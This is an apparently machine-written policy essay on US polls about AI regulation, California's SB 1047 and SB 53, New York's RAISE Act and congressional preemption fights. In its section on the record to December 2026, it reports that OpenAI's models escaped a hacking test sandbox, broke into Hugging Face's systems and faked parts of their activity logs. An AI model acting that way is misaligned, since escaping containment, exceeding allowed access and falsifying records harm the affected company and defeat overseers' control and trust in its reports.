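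The incidents did not obviously change the answer to the Economist's question. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that an Economist/YouGov poll in May had already found 71% saying "too fast", the same share as in October. The October figure covers only registered voters, so this comparison could miss a small change among all adults.

### Why Quinnipiac and CBS differ by 22 points

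Quinnipiac and CBS both polled adults and offered four options ranging from stopping to speeding up. Yet 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop or slow down, compared with 55% of CBS's. The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3 points. The 22-point gap is about five times as large, so sampling error cannot explain it.

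Most of the gap is in support for stopping, which was 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll. Support for slowing down was similar, at 47% and 43%. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options. CBS offered a plain stop, which sounds permanent, while a stop that lasts until somebody has checked the product sounds more like ordinary prudence. Quinnipiac's wording also gives a reason for restraint and implies that nobody has evaluated these systems yet. Its options for keeping the same pace or going faster included no reason for doing so, such as staying ahead of China.

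This explanation is plausible, but the two polls cannot establish it because they differed in other ways. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems, while CBS asked about AI research in general, and Quinnipiac's interviews took place about a week later. Earlier questions in the surveys may also have affected the answers, and the samples may have differed in ways that weighting did not correct. YouGov, which conducted the CBS poll, recruits volunteers for the panel behind its Economist polls (YouGov, 2026). CBS News (2026) described weighting an earlier AI poll by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote.

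Nobody appears to have run an experiment to isolate the phrase's effect. A pollster could put CBS's question to 2,000 people and add "until their safety can be evaluated" for a random half of them. Both halves would come from the same panel, respond on the same days and answer the same earlier questions. If their answers differed by much more than 4 points, the added words would almost certainly be the cause.

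The AP-NORC poll helps with the question of timing because it interviewed adults on almost the same days as Quinnipiac. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 13 points lower than the share in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to slow down or stop. Perhaps about one American in eight has no complaint about the pace but would still hold companies back until someone has tested their systems, which is a coherent view. Many of these people may also have formed a view only when Quinnipiac gave them options.

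Majorities in both the Quinnipiac and CBS polls favor slower development, so that finding does not depend on the disputed phrase. The share who want a stop seems to depend on what "stop" means. The 12% figure measures support for halting development indefinitely, and the 30% figure measures support for halting it until a condition is met, so neither is the true figure.

In April 2023, shortly after technology leaders called in an open letter for a pause on some AI research, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about the idea. It found 51% in favor, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version had mentioned more than a thousand. It also added that other leaders disagreed. These changes probably account for part of the drop, although support was still 60% in a YouGov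 version that also included an opposing argument.

Polls differed much more on whether AI would do more good than harm. Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. Rethink Priorities offered more answer choices between good and harm, which left fewer people in the middle. The samples also differed, so it is impossible to know how much each difference contributed.

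### Human survival, trust and the two parties

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Some of that difference may reflect a real rise in concern, but the pollsters, samples and wording also differed.

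Concern about extinction is also hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that people who say they are concerned may mean that the event is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It asked about these separately in its own survey. Only 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Asked about the harms of AI in general, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life. Quinnipiac's 73% may include many people who consider extinction unlikely and seldom think about it.

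In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. This matches the earlier surveys in which misuse worried more people than rogue AI, even though Quinnipiac interviewed people amid news about agents. About 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

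Only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some and 45% had none. Respondents supported, by 86% to 9%, requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Like the Rutgers question about strict regulation, this question mentions a downside, though a vague one. Slower development could mean a later chatbot upgrade or a delayed cancer drug, and people might feel differently about the two.

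AP-NORC found similar priorities in a random sample. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that highly. Competition with China is the Trump administration's main argument against a slowdown, yet it was the goal that the fewest people rated highly, although Republicans cared about it more than Democrats did.

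Voters who want AI restrained do not have an obvious party to vote for. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports AP-NORC figures showing that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders note that even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought it was better equipped than the other. Among adults, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Elections do little to convey the concerns of people who see no difference between the candidates. But neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet, so either could gain by taking up the issue.

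### Forced choices and interested sponsors

A forced-choice question asks people to choose between competing positions, which makes them compare a proposal with something else. People asked only whether they agree with a single statement can approve of it without thinking about alternatives, and some tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) relies mainly on forced choices. The institute, which advocates stronger oversight of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through volunteer web panels on June 10 and 11, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points. Its central questions used three positions. The first, mandatory standards, would require companies to take safety and security measures with their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control.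 The second, no regulation, would make users bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. The third, a ban, would forbid systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute also asked how to review models and whether to allow data centers nearby. People could answer "not sure", and between 13% and about 22% did on the questions below.

| Preferred option | Support | Alternative | Support |
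|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | 66% | Temporary ban on stronger AI | 21% |
| Temporary ban on stronger AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Required government review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% |
| Local data center with AI guardrails | 73% | Local data center without AI rules | 6% |
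| No local data center | 57% | Local data center without AI rules | 21% |
| Local data center with AI guardrails | 47% | No local data center | 38% |

Voters as a group put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Asking about only one pair of options can mislead. An advocate of a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose one over no regulation, but that support fell by two-thirds when the alternative was standards. Support for refusing a local data center likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed, although the refusal was worded identically both times. Both figures come from the same poll, taken over the same two days, so the drop is much better evidence that alternatives matter than any comparison between different pollsters would be.

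A critic would first object to the alternatives that the institute chose. Hardly anybody defends leaving everything to users, and even people who oppose new AI laws usually expect companies to obey the existing ones, so the standards option's 78% to 8% lead over that position was easy to get. Its lead shrank to 62% to 24% against company-led standards, which are closer to what parts of the industry have wanted. The standards option also mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, which makes choosing anything else feel like accepting those dangers. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection and included drawbacks such as slower innovation, but its own staff wrote and reviewed the questions.

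Some of the institute's conclusions go further than its questions support. It reports that large majorities of both parties (72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans) "accept" a local data center with guardrails. Those figures match a question that offered two options, both of which allowed the data center. When people could reject the data center, support for the version with guardrails was 47%.

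The institute's most striking numbers come from agree-or-disagree questions. In one, 86% of the voters surveyed agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question did not mention how one would work or what it might cost. In another, 84% agreed with a single statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, which left voters who accepted only one of these claims without a good answer.

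The institute's volunteer panels may also have missed many worried young people. Among the voters it polled, only 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Pew asked a random panel a similar question in the same month and found only a small gap between the youngest and oldest adults. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. These polls are not directly comparable, because their questions and age bands differ.

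In the institute's defense, it published every question along with the full results, so that readers can make these criticisms for themselves. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. That is useful evidence about the institute's panel. It does not show that the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same ones. The best reason to believe in a majority for mandatory rules is that pollsters with less at stake keep finding one, including Quinnipiac with a question that mentioned slower development. The institute's own eight ways of asking about federal oversight produced support between 59% and 78%, and only 16% of its voters would bar states from regulating AI. (Polls by opposing sides on a California safety bill differed far more.)

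Large majorities can include many people who know little about the subject. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults supported making companies disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems and 11% opposed it, with no undecided respondents in the published results. Yet in the same survey, 56% chose an option saying they were not familiar enough with the situation to judge whether to trust the government or Anthropic on a model's safety. People who cannot judge a model themselves have good reason to want someone else to check it, so their support for disclosure still has value. But such support may weaken when opponents advertise against a particular bill.

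### How AI ranks against other issues

Americans now place AI high on lists of what they fear. In a Chapman University survey, they were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, October 2026). AI ranks much lower among the issues they consider priorities, but it is rising.

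In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people picked the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue grew as much over the year, and AI reached the level of crime and taxes. It remained far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%) and jobs and the economy (44%). In the October survey, 66% also wanted more regulation of AI, so at least 45% wanted it without placing AI among their top five issues.

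Gallup uses a stricter test, in which interviewers telephone a random sample of people and ask them to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology", the category most likely to contain AI, in August and September 2026. The share had been below half a percent in every month from January to July except April (Gallup, 2026). In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation or the cost of living, and 10% immigration.

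Navigator's 21% and Gallup's 1% are compatible. Navigator's respondents pick five issues from a list, so they see AI as an option and can choose it after the cost of living and health care. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI themselves and put it ahead of almost everything else. Gallup may also count some people who fear losing their jobs to AI under "unemployment", though that category was at only 1% too.

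An issue can score low on Gallup's question and still have political force. Abortion was also at 1% in September and guns were below half a percent, yet both have organized supporters and opponents who give money and choose candidates because of them. A small group that votes based on AI could matter more to a legislator than a large majority that merely prefers regulation. None of these surveys measures how many people vote that way.

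In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 42% of respondents picked nuclear war from a list as the most likely cause of human extinction. About 4% picked AI, fewer than picked asteroids or pandemics. The same respondents favored a federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, by 70% to 21%. Support for strict regulation was already common when few people considered AI a leading danger, so that support alone doesn't show that people would do much to get such regulation.

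### Which worries lead people to act

Headlines about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result from experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. The experiments tested some critics' argument that extinction warnings distract people from current harms. The same review notes that the finding covers individuals only. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so concern about extinction could still draw both away from other problems.

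Hoes and Gilardi measured concern but not willingness to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so people couldn't rate every message as important. A message scores near zero if people pick it as best about as often as worst.

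Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk ranked last overall.

These scores are relative, so the winning theme may still move few people to act. The study also measured which messages people found compelling, without requiring them to sign or send anything. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise campaigns, including the Seismic Foundation, and they want to find messages that mobilize the public. That gives them some reason to get the ranking right, but also to overstate how much messages can achieve. Their search data, however, do record behavior. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and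 summits on AI risk, and rose in late August 2025 amid news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

Jobs are a less promising theme than their score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about AI and employment but rarely connected the issue with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. However, Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. If those workers respond by retraining, they will put no pressure on AI developers, and some may become their customers.

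Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages are weak partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because they have nothing in their own experience to compare extinction with. Nuclear war is equally deadly, yet it has inspired large protest movements. They explain this difference by noting that by 1983, when the television film *The Day After* affected opinion about nuclear weapons, the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

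If that reply is right, visible AI accidents could make warnings about catastrophe more persuasive than they were in the 2025 test. Navigator's October 2026 survey provides slight evidence for this. When people chose their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose the economy and 35% chose society. But the safety option combined scams and cyberattacks with weapons and threats to humanity, so people could have chosen it because they were worried only about scams.

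## State safety laws in California and New York

The surveys show broad support for mandatory safety rules in general. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with specific rules, and most of the companies it would have applied to opposed it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the bill's final text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. The American Prospect reported that no known model was thought to have cost that much yet.

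The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat their tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill barred them from releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

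California's attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have collected up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

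Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security California, sponsored the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Anthropic first lobbied for changes, then wrote, after Wiener amended the bill in August, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

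One serious objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, feared that companies would stop publishing these models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but developers still had to take reasonable care over the risks of many modified copies.

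Opponents also appealed directly to Governor Gavin Newsom. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who knew him socially, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies, including donations from employees. These donations do not show that money changed their positions, because all three represented parts of Silicon Valley and had reason to defend its employers anyway. The legislature passed the bill in late August by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

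### The rival polls

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate used polls to claim public support. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its July results in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September, AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI, and reported it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

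| | AIPI, July 9 | Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and margin of error | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.1 | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 |
| Description of the bill | Developers must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | A new state agency would determine "how AI models can be developed"; "small startup companies" could pay tens of millions in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certified compliance, a new state board, lawsuits by the attorney general |
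| Arguments for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Red tape, harm to small and open-source developers, companies leaving California | Companies leaving, with their investment and jobs | Harm to open-source AI, more power for a few companies |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
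| Neutral or unsure | 22% | 26% | 13% |

The July and August questions both included the warning that companies might leave California, so that argument alone cannot explain the 31-point gap in support. The Chamber's question gave no reason to support the bill, and it followed a statement that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years. Its description was also misleading because, although fines of tens of millions of dollars were possible, a company that spends over $100 million on training one model is not a small startup. The Chamber told The American Prospect that it had taken the wording from the bill and emphasized the penalties.

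AIPI's July question, by contrast, favored the bill. It left out the audits and the new state division that would oversee developers, and it described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound less reasonable. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately, the new division got the least support, at 53%. Even a fair description that began with the division might therefore have lowered support for the whole bill.

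The September poll is the best evidence of the three, because Ball had reason to resist wording that favored the bill. The question mentioned the audits, the board and the lawsuits, and 62% still supported the bill. The lead was smaller when respondents saw who was on each side, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the critics. None of the three polls randomly split its sample and gave one half the Chamber's description of the bill and the other half AIPI's.

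The polls also differed on whether California should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% preferred federal rules and 25% preferred state rules. The September poll asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47% wanted the state to take the lead, while 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. The September question was closer to the choice Newsom faced, since Congress had passed no such law.

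### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and warned against curtailing innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

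A year after raising the objection about size, Newsom signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. This is hard to reconcile with his objection unless he accepted the threshold because the duties attached to it were lighter, which would limit the harm a crude threshold could do. That explanation suggests he cared more about the burden on developers than about the danger from small models.

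Senator Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### SB 53, the narrower replacement

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would largely design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state would gain ways to check. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

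California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold, its requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, and some of its protection for whistleblowers. A developer with over $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in one incident. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

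Wiener dropped the audits, the required shutdown ability, the release ban and the checks on cloud customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the shutdown and cloud rules, along with new liability for harm, among the criticized features of SB 1047. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed this requirement. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the removal as one of many changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

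Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, a change Winshell (2025) criticizes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The amendments removed contractors and limited protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on older California law, which protects employees who report violations of the law.

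Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. OpenAI and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce said it would drop its opposition if lawmakers amended the bill. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI.

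### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Their version forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasts it with SB 53, which had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. An industry super PAC later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress.

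Tech companies lobbied against New York's bill for the rest of the year, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. The legislators resisted, and she signed the act in December after they agreed to amend it. The agreed version drops the release ban, cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue rather than those that had spent $100 million on computing.

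The sponsors kept some rules that go beyond California's. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and help pay for a new state office that oversees them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act that Hochul signed, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same main elements in all three states' laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

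### What the laws add to existing practice

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required, with a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer follows its own published framework; no set tests or release ban | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, plus a yearly audit report | Yes, plus a report with each new model | As in SB 53, but "in detail" |
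| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | State suits for damages; penalties up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Penalties up to $1 million | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million; no private lawsuits |

Leading developers already did much of what these laws require. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, SB 1047's supporters promoted the bill by noting that many developers were already doing similar testing and disclosure. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its outside audits would still have been new, because they would have let someone other than the developer judge whether its precautions were good enough.

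Senator Wiener's office likewise said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The law makes it illegal to ignore a published framework or to mislead the public about following it. It also created the incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risks. But developers still write the frameworks, and they can legally weaken a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The RAISE Act mainly adds detail, faster reports and an office with staff to read them.

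The fines are small compared with the commercial stakes. In the worked example earlier, releasing a model three months early gained the developer $500 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that, so the fine alone would not deter the release even if the state were certain to impose it. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation, $10 million on a $100 million model, would not have deterred it either, but that bill's stronger threats were damages and a court order to stop. SB 53 may still deter misconduct indirectly, since reporters and people suing the company could use a proven violation.

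### The record up to December 2026

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. State officials said at an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The law requires a report if an incident causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk comes about, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't have to be reported if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

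KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the exception for tests covered this incident. That is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would still have needed to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

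Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That definition fits the break-in better than anything in SB 53, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk of mass casualties had demonstrably risen.

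Compliance with the rest of SB 53 is hard to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". ARI had warned in 2025 that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

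Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The state's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027. It will combine and anonymize the reports, so it may reveal little about any one company.

The break-in did change the politics. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom signed two bills that outline a framework for independent audits of AI systems, a year after lawmakers had removed audits from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how to implement the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters as unsettled,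 including how detailed the frameworks should be.

### Did public support produce these laws?

Politicians noticed the polls. Bauer-Kahan told KQED that "the public is there" and that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates", although she was discussing bills against discrimination by algorithms. The Chamber of Commerce got its poll into a Politico newsletter just before the final votes on SB 1047, presumably because it expected public opinion to influence legislators. Public support may also help explain why Newsom promised further action in his veto message instead of dismissing the problem.

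The timing, however, suggests that public support was not the main cause. A majority already favored SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it, and there is no sign that a surge of support persuaded him to sign SB 53 a year later. The clearest change was that SB 53 required much less of developers.

AIPI's July 2024 survey doesn't suggest that California voters wanted the concessions. In that survey, 73% of Californians supported requiring an emergency shutdown ability and about 70% supported liability for catastrophic harm, both of which Wiener later left out. Only 14% considered SB 1047 too aggressive. The questions mentioned no costs, so the figures probably exaggerate how firmly people held these views.

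Politicians also had little reason to fear losing votes over this issue. In the same survey, 47% said a state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely. People overestimate how much a single bill will affect their vote, especially just after answering a dozen questions about it. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics.

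Advocacy groups and a few committed legislators supplied the bills, and experts supplied the principles behind SB 53. The public probably contributed mainly by making it safe for legislators of both parties to vote for AI rules, and SB 53 passed its first Senate vote by 37 to 0. But few people would choose a candidate over the issue, and public support did not stop either governor from moving the rules toward what the industry would accept. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on "a bill that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign".

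## Congress and the attempts to override state AI laws

State AI laws restrain developers only while they remain in force. Since 2025, large technology companies and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override these laws through preemption. In this fight, people who wanted AI restrained only had to stop a law from passing, whereas in California and New York they had to get one passed.

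### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, congressional Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The ban was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and White House technology advisers also pushed for it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate.

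Inside Privacy reports that the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. These officials had their own powers to defend. According to Axios (2025), the Republican senators who resisted thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked that the ban put popular internet grants at risk.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the proposed ban on state AI laws would block state protections for privacy and children's online safety. She and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws. PBS reports that the changes protected child safety measures and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The country music industry had championed that act. But Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing "problems with the language", and joined the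 Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The ban was less unpopular among senators than that vote suggests. Only one voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters must have given up and voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat the ban. Cruz claimed the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. He had a motive to say so, but if he was right, a few senators with local concerns, such as a law protecting Nashville's singers, mattered more than national opinion. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's reasons were also about existing state laws, such as those against robocalls and deepfakes, rather than the most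 advanced models.

### What the polls on preemption asked

Most voters opposed preemption in the two polls on the subject included in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In May 2025, Echelon Insights found that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. In November 2025, YouGov found that 57% opposed adding AI preemption to the annual defense bill, while 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%.

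Both polls had sponsors that favor keeping state laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, paid for the first, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, paid for the second. Public Citizen, which also campaigns against preemption, paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them, which makes it hard to judge from its summary whether they were balanced. The YouGov question also combined preemption with putting it in a military spending bill, and someone could accept the first but object to the second. About a quarter of respondents, and a third of Trump voters, took neither side.

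Opposition was much higher when the question mentioned children. In the Echelon poll, 81% agreed that Congress should not ban states from enacting or enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. Politicians seem to have understood this, because Cruz's compromise and later attempts at preemption exempted child safety laws.

Voters in the Echelon poll trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, while far more people in the Annenberg survey wanted the federal government to take the lead than the states. These results are compatible because people can want Washington to lead and still not want it to stop their state from acting, particularly when Congress has passed nothing. A national standard is fairly popular, but that support doesn't extend to a ban on state rules.

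### Preemption without Congress

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for preemption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt failed too, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

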